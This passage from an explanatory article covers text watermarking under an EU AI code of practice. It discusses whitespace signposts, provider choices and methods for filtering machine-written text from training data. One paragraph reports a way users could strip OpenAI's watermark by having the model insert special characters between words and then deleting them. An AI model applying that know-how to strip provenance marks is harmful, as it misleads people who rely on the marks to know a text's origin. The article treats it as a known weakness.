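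Hidden characters could still have a place beside the watermark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together so that people don't have to try every company's detector. One permitted solution is a "signpost", an openly documented mark in the content that shows which detector to use. The Code suggests the signpost could be an imperceptible machine-readable mark, and a pattern of spaces fits that description.

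A two-byte provider number takes 13 spaces in Innamark's encoding. A text at the 200-token threshold has about 150 words, enough for eleven copies of the number. Losing the number would do limited harm, because the watermark in the wording would still be there for anyone willing to try all the detectors. Forgery would matter less too, because anyone who followed a forged number to a provider's detector would find no watermark.

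The Code requires that a signpost not weaken the other watermark. The provider would have to add the special spaces after the model finished writing, and the detector would have to change them back to ordinary spaces before splitting the text into tokens. Otherwise the special spaces would disturb the pattern they point to.

A developer who filters training data would find the signpost more useful than the watermark it points to, because they could use it to tell that a signatory's system had produced the text without needing a key or asking anyone. Signatories can instead choose solutions that leave the text unchanged, such as a shared detector or a standard way to send queries. Companies that have just assured their users that they add no hidden characters may well prefer these.

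### What the providers chose

Anthropic published its support page on 11 August 2026 and explained its method three days later. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. According to its current support page, 19 models carry the text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

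The page lists one gap that matters for bulk text. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or two related settings, which control how random the choice of words is. The watermark works by replacing that randomness, so there is little to replace when a customer turns it down.

Anthropic also marks more than the law requires. The guidelines exempt translations, but a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. This confirms part of Axios' warning about press offices that have Claude translate their releases. Marking translations also suits a training filter, for which the origin of the wording matters more than the origin of the ideas.

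About 190 organisations had signed the Code by August, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Lawson (2026) in *Claude AI Watermark*. Signing does not necessarily commit an organisation to watermarking text, because the Code has separate sections for companies that build AI systems and those that publish with them, and a signatory can opt out of a section. A company that accepts the section for builders commits to putting an imperceptible watermark in longer text or using an alternative it can prove is as good.

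Google had the least to change because it was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024. That October, it released the code so that other developers could use the method with their own keys. The code alone doesn't let outsiders detect the watermark in Google's own text, because they don't have Google's key. United Nations University, citing industry coverage, reports that SynthID covers text as well as photos, audio and video.

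OpenAI was more reluctant. In August 2024 it wrote that its unreleased text watermark withstood local changes such as light paraphrasing, but not translation or rewording by another model. Users could also get around it by asking the model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. The model chose each word with the special character before it, but the detector sees the previous word there instead. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections still hold, but if OpenAI accepted the Code's first section, they no longer excuse it from marking text.

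The Code encourages Meta and other companies that release open-weight models to build the marking into the model itself. Whoever runs the model can leave out a watermark that depends on how the software draws tokens, just as they can leave out a changed decoder.

### Filtering with each method

A classifier can learn from examples to distinguish machine-written text from human text, without any cooperation from providers. Two of the web surveys used one such classifier, Open Pangram. Bontcheva and colleagues judge that these detectors are not yet mature enough to satisfy Article 50, but some mistakes that would be unacceptable in a legal label are acceptable when filtering training data.

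A rough comparison can use 100 English pages, 33 of them written by machines. The classifier's error rates come from Visokay and colleagues, whose figures are 72.5% of machine-written text found and 4.5% of human pages flagged by mistake. The other figures are assumptions: that providers mark 60% of machine-written pages, that half of the whitespace marks survive, that a detector with the right key finds 90% of the watermarks in the wording, and that the developer's own models wrote a fifth of the machine-written pages.

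| Filter | Machine-written pages removed | Human pages removed | Machine-written share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| The developer's own watermark | 6 | 0 | 29% |
| A whitespace mark that all can read | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| All providers' watermarks, with every key | 18 | 0 | 18% |
| Classifier | 24 | 3 | 12% |

The classifier does better, even though it loses three human-written pages. Its lead is probably smaller in practice, because the 72.5% applies to text written entirely by a machine, and many web pages mix human and machine writing. The lost pages may also share a trait, such as a formulaic style or limited English, and losing them would then reduce the variety that the developer wanted to protect. New models can also make a classifier out of date without warning.

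Marks can help show whether the classifier needs retraining, at least for the models that write the mark. A developer that already has a set of pages with U+2004 in place of every ordinary space can restore the ordinary spaces, run the classifier on those pages and see how many it recognises.

Developers can't yet achieve the result in the row for all providers' watermarks. Even if every company made its detector available, a developer would have to send each page to every detector. At 1,000 pages a second, ten billion pages would take about 116 days per provider, and the Code encourages limits on the rate of requests. A developer can search for a hidden character on its own computers when they are already reading the page.

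None of these methods excludes the others. A developer could check for the hidden character first, then for its own watermark, and run the classifier on what remains, with a core of older text that needs no check at all:

| Method | Who can read it | What it survives | Cost | Use for filtering training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden character, such as U+2004 | Anyone | Copying and most editing, but not whitespace cleaning, retyping or paraphrase | Almost nothing to write or read, but it disrupts searches and some files | Reliable hits if the character is rare elsewhere, with many pages missed |
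| Signed record in the text | Anyone with the right software | Copying of the whole text; any change to the wording breaks the match | Keys, certificates and thousands of invisible characters | Confirms which company's system issued a text, where the record is still attached |
| Statistical watermark | Whoever has the key or access to the detector | Copying, reformatting, retyping and light editing, but rarely paraphrase | Little for the provider; the text must be long and leave the model a choice | Good for a company's own output, hardly usable for anyone else's |
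| Trained classifier | Anyone who can run it | Anything that leaves the style intact | A model run on every page, regular retraining and some lost human text | Finds the most machine-written pages today |
| Data from before 2022 | Anyone with an archived copy | Later changes to the web do not affect the copy | No knowledge of later events | A core of almost entirely human text |
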